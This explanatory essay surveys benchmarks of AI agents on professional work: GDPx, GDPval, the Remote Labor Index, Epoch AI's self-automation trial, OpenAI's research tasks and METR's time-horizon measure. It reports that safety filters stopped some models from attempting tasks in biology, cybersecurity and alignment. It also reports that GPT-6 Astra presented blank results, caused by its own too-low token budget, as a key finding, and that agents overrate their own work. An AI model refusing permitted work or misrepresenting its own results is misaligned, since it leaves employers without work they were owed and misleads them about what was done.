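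Fourteen specialist companies helped write the 206 tasks. At launch on 1 November 2026, the best model, Opus 5.5, scored 12%, and almost every model scored exactly zero in finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% by 26 November.

Finance and law tasks are graded all-or-nothing by default, which makes these scores particularly low. An agent that meets each of a task's ten requirements 90% of the time averages 90% with partial credit, but only about 35% if it must meet all ten, assuming its errors are independent. All-or-nothing grading is fairer for a tax return, where one wrong figure makes the whole return wrong, than for a slide deck, which is still useful with one weak slide.

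Refusals also lower some scores, because safety filters sometimes stop models from OpenAI and Anthropic from attempting tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment (the study of how to make AI behave as intended). A refusal is as bad as a failure for an employer who needs the work done, but it is weak evidence of what the model can do.

The leaderboard for SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* lists 20 models and no people. The designers looked for tasks that the leading models usually fail, so the 12% partly reflects that choice and doesn't show that a typical professional would do better. An experienced chip designer might solve most of the chip tasks, or only a few in the same time, and would probably fail nearly all the biology tasks.

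Scores on these three tests therefore can't show whether models are better or worse than professionals. GDPval does compare models with people, but its clear, self-contained briefs leave out much of what makes the work difficult.

### Winning comparisons and doing the job

GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that need personal data, a company's own software, conversations with other people or a lot of unwritten know-how. For example, registered nurses have the second-highest total earnings of any occupation in GDPval, but a model that writes better care plans than nurses do can't take a patient's blood pressure or notice that someone looks worse than they did an hour ago. The 220 public GDPval tasks cover only 208 of 1,470 tasks listed in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations.

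The comparison also starts after someone has decided what the task is. Much of a manager's job is working out that the team needs written instructions for reservations, finding out why the old ones failed and persuading people to follow the new ones, but GDPval tests only the writing of the document. Models also did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

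Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time a professional would save by letting a model try first, then checking the result and redoing it if it isn't good enough. If w is the model's win rate, the average time is

model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

A professional needed 404 minutes on average for the public tasks, and reviewing a model's deliverable took 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate was 39%, so the total is

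4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = about 360 minutes

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professional, but the whole process of using it was only 1.12 times as fast as working without it. With GPT-4o, the process took longer than working without AI.

Putting GPT-5.5's 84.9% into the same formula, with the times unchanged, reduces the total to about 175 minutes, less than half of what the professional needs alone. Reviewing would take nearly two-thirds of that time. The estimate could be too high, because people get quicker at checking a familiar system's work, and a professional's own work often needs review as well. It also assumes that the reviewer always recognises a bad deliverable, and it leaves out the harm from a catastrophic one that gets through.

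This fits Brand and Burnham's prediction that systems with high scores on such tests will change professionals' jobs before replacing them. People would spend less time producing documents and more time deciding what to ask for and checking what comes back, as many programmers already do. To replace a professional completely, a system would also have to decide what to produce and check the results well enough for an employer to stop supervising it.

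Tests closer to a whole job have so far given lower scores. In February 2026, the best GDPval score was 74%, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses complete freelance projects, was 4%. Hong (2026) tried six newer models on Epoch AI's own office tasks, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

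## Freelance projects and everyday office tasks given to AI agents

GDPval's tasks took professionals about seven hours and came with clear briefs. Freelance projects are often longer, and a client usually pays only for a finished product that is good enough to use. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 such projects, worth $143,991 in total. Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects in which graders judge an agent's deliverable at least as good as the paid professional's. The highest rate was 2.5% in October 2025 and 41.3% thirteen months later.

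### Projects that people had already done

The test comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They hired 358 experienced freelancers through the website Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Most of the projects came from these samples, and the rest included work the team found online and used with permission. Each project has a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's deliverable.

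The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including product design, architecture, animation, game development, audio and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. Brand and Burnham describe a 60-hour project in which the freelancer had to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds from photographs, plus five animations showing their features. Another project, arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments, took about 30 hours.

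The team left out work that involves talking to the client, working in a group or waiting months for a result. They also left out anything that graders couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as the server side of a website. The projects therefore lean toward pictures, video and sound, where models are relatively weak. The share of all remote work that AI can do could be higher or lower than the 41.3% automation rate on these projects.

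A grader reads the brief, looks through the files and compares the AI's deliverable with the professional's. Unlike GDPval's graders, they know which is which. They decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The team had tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. Three people grade each deliverable, spending about 11 minutes each, and the majority decides.

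Graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two graders who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The figure is therefore little evidence of how reliable the grading is now that the best agents pass much more often. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's deliverables became more complex.

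Outsiders can't easily check the grading either, since the team keeps 230 of the projects private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page labels the test "Not enough info". The rates also don't measure how often a second professional given the same brief would match the first, so we don't know how far below 100% a competent freelancer would score.

### Eight seconds of an eight-minute video

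Mazeika and colleagues sorted the graders' complaints from about 400 evaluations in 2025. A deliverable could have several faults.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. In other cases, a house looked different from one view to the next, or a floor plan didn't match the client's sketch. A person would notice most of these faults at a glance. The team thinks many failures happened because the agents couldn't check their own work, especially in architecture and game development, where checking means looking around a 3D model or playing the game.

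The agents did better at making sound effects, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designing logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts. The leading agent, Manus, completed six projects worth a total of $1,720. These were 2.5% of the projects but 1.2% of the total value, so they were worth less than average.

### From six projects to ninety-nine

The July 2026 rates come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November rates from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

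| Agent or model | Results from | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Fable 5.2 produced acceptable deliverables for 99 of the 240 projects (41.3%), so a client would have to reject its work on nearly six in ten.

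Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that this result alone shows that the model can handle tasks AI could not do before. He also notes that Opus 5.5 still scores slightly higher on GDPval-AA, where an AI judge compares deliverables. Evidently a model can get much better at finishing difficult projects without producing office documents that an AI judge prefers.

### How much came from better scaffolding

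Some of the rise came from better scaffolding, the tools and instructions around the model. Brand and Burnham report that in the first trials, an agent had one hour and a computer with little relevant software to do projects that had taken people an average of 29 hours. GPT-5 completed four projects with scaffolding that let it type commands, but only two with scaffolding that had it operate a desktop by looking at screenshots and clicking.

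Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the team extended the time limit and installed more software, so better tools alone were evidently not enough for the models of that time.

By July the agents had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor and more than 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D work and Audacity for sound. The Center for AI Safety added a second agent, called a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief. The first agent then made revisions until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. The center reports that this improved results, but gives no rates without the critic, so we can't tell how much it added.

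By a rough calculation, the new scaffolding accounts for at most just over a third of the improvement up to July. The best rate rose by about 11.7 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. Opus 4.8, which had the new scaffolding, was 4.2 points ahead of Opus 4.6. Even if that whole lead came from the scaffolding, the better model would account for the other 7.5 points, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used the same scaffolding. The calculation is rough because a stronger model may get more out of a critic, and because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, since its tokens cost more.

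In November, Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Better scaffolding is unlikely to explain such a large gap unless Anthropic gave Fable 5.2 much better tools.

An agent with a low success rate may not save money. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project and succeeded at 15.8% of them, each acceptable deliverable would cost about $950, while the professionals charged about $600 on average. The actual cost was lower because the center set the limit high enough that few runs would reach it. However, a client would also have to pay someone to identify the acceptable deliverables.

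### A convincing picture of a bathroom

One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A grader who looked only at the picture would have missed this.

The center tried grading the work with an AI judge, adjusted to accept about 3% of the deliverables from four earlier models, as human graders had. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted only 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but made the newest ones look two to three times as successful as they were. The center says this is because judging a 3D project requires opening and operating professional software, which AI agents still do poorly.

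The critic in the scaffolding probably has similar blind spots. Fable 5's engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The center published three examples of Fable 5's work, including the ring, and considered none good enough to deliver.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Freelancers can often work from a brief alone, but employees also need to know how their organisation does things. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to get AI agents to do his job in February 2026. The agents failed every task, although he predicted that AI would succeed by the end of the decade.

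Epoch AI, which studies trends in artificial intelligence, ran a larger trial that October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and the design of new research. Each model had its own Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

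Epoch graded the results with a rubric listing what it expects from an employee's work. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

One of Astra's tasks was to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget, which limits how much a model can write, too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human researcher could also set the limit too low, but would probably suspect the set-up after seeing so many blank answers.

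In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart so full of information that it was hard to read, while a human designer made a simple, clean one. The leading models generally did best at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, and did worse when they had to infer a pattern from examples or decide what mattered.

A score of 65% is still a failure because an employee has to meet the whole standard. If the AI meets thirteen of the twenty items in a rubric for a short report, the editor has to find and fix seven faults without knowing in advance where they are. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised all the deliverables if a person had submitted them.

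The score also doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the items it meets may be the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

The 65% average excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average could stay at 65% while AI takes over more of the work, so the number of tasks removed would be a better measure of progress.

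None of the six models Hong tested in November met the standard either, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked on Epoch's general index of AI ability. Fable 5.2's much better result on freelance work is consistent with this, because a freelance project counts as a success if one deliverable is acceptable, while Epoch wanted to know whether it could rely on a model to keep doing a task. The freelance briefs also contained all the necessary information. Still, 11 tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and another employer might have found more tasks that AI could take over.

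### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI gives its agents some of its own research work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October they completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied greatly by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing serving code, the software that runs trained models for users.

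Part of the rise might come from a change in the tasks. The figures understate the agents' improvement if OpenAI's researchers had started giving them harder work by October, but overstate it if the researchers had learned to avoid tasks the agents would probably fail.

As with GDPval, an agent can save time even if it fails more often than it succeeds. If a task takes a person three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes twenty minutes, the average saving is about twenty minutes at a 23% success rate and about an hour at 46%, provided that the person notices every failure.

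Most research projects take much longer than four hours. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave agents the larger goal of discovering a new training technique as useful as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best ideas achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement.

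This was a hard comparison because the human technique was a published success, and many people who tried to find one like it would also fail. But the result suggests that doing well on pieces of research lasting a few hours isn't enough to produce a whole project.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses the time people need for a task as a scale for AI ability. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It works like this:

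1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's horizon.

An agent with an eight-hour horizon fails at about half of the tasks that take a person eight hours. The eight hours refers to the person's working time, and the agent may finish such a task in ten minutes.

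Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. A year later, METR estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which would mean about four doublings. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks that the model couldn't do.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in 2025 that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. The Center for AI Safety's results on freelance projects support them, at least outside software, because success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the work took people longer. Transcribing a piece of music is still too hard for current agents, though a skilled musician can do it quickly. The same agents can do in minutes some programming or digital art that would take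 a person hours.

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. In one comparison, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a program's maintainers to fix its faults. A task that takes a newcomer two hours might take an experienced employee ten minutes, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may save that employee very little time.

Another weakness is that METR mostly relies on automatic scoring. When it checked Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work on 18 real programming tasks in 2025, the code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use.

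OpenAI's figures suggest that horizons are shorter in everyday work than on tests. Its agents succeeded a little less than half the time at tasks of two to four hours, so their horizon on that work was probably under four hours in October 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, an older model, was several times as long. The agents and tasks differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but a shorter horizon is plausible because a company's daily work is often less clearly defined than a test and has no automatic scorer.

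### How small errors compound

Long tasks could be harder than short ones because small errors compound. If errors are independent and any one ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right with probability r completes n steps with probability rⁿ. Suppose an agent prepares a small company's annual accounts in 100 steps, each of which would take a person five minutes, or a little over eight hours in total. The last column of the table gives the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to 50%.

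| Success per step | Success on all 100 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Each time the error rate halves, the horizon doubles. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step would hardly show up on a test of single steps, but it makes the agent far more likely to get the accounts right. Steady reductions in the error rate could therefore produce the rapid growth in METR's measurements.

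A horizon based on 50% success can also give an employer too much confidence. If the agent gets each five-minute step right 99% of the time, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, or almost six hours of human work, without an error. If the employer needs the whole task to be right 99% of the time, the agent can do only one step.

Catching mistakes makes an agent much more likely to complete a long task correctly. If the agent gets 99% of steps right and then finds and fixes 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps remain wrong. Its chance of getting all 100 steps right rises from 37% to 82%. This is the reason for adding a critic, although the gain depends on the critic noticing errors the first agent missed.

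The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that METR's data fit a similar model fairly well. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The agent should therefore succeed 80% of the time at tasks about a third as long as its horizon. METR found that tasks had to be about a fifth as long, so success falls more gradually than the model predicts. Agents fail at some short tasks and succeed at some very long ones, much as their mistakes on easy questions cluster on particular questions.

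The freelance projects are the worst fit for the model in which errors compound at a constant rate. Under that model, an agent that completed 60% of ten-hour projects would complete 36% of twenty-hour projects and 13% of forty-hour ones. The Center for AI Safety found no such decline. Agents probably fail at this kind of work more often because they lack a particular skill than because small errors pile up. An agent that can't pick out the notes in a recording, for example, will fail to transcribe it whether the job takes ten minutes or ten hours.

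Making fewer errors per step wouldn't have fixed Astra's experiment at Epoch either. The token budget was wrong from the start, so a fifth of the results would have been blank even if Astra had carried out every later step perfectly.
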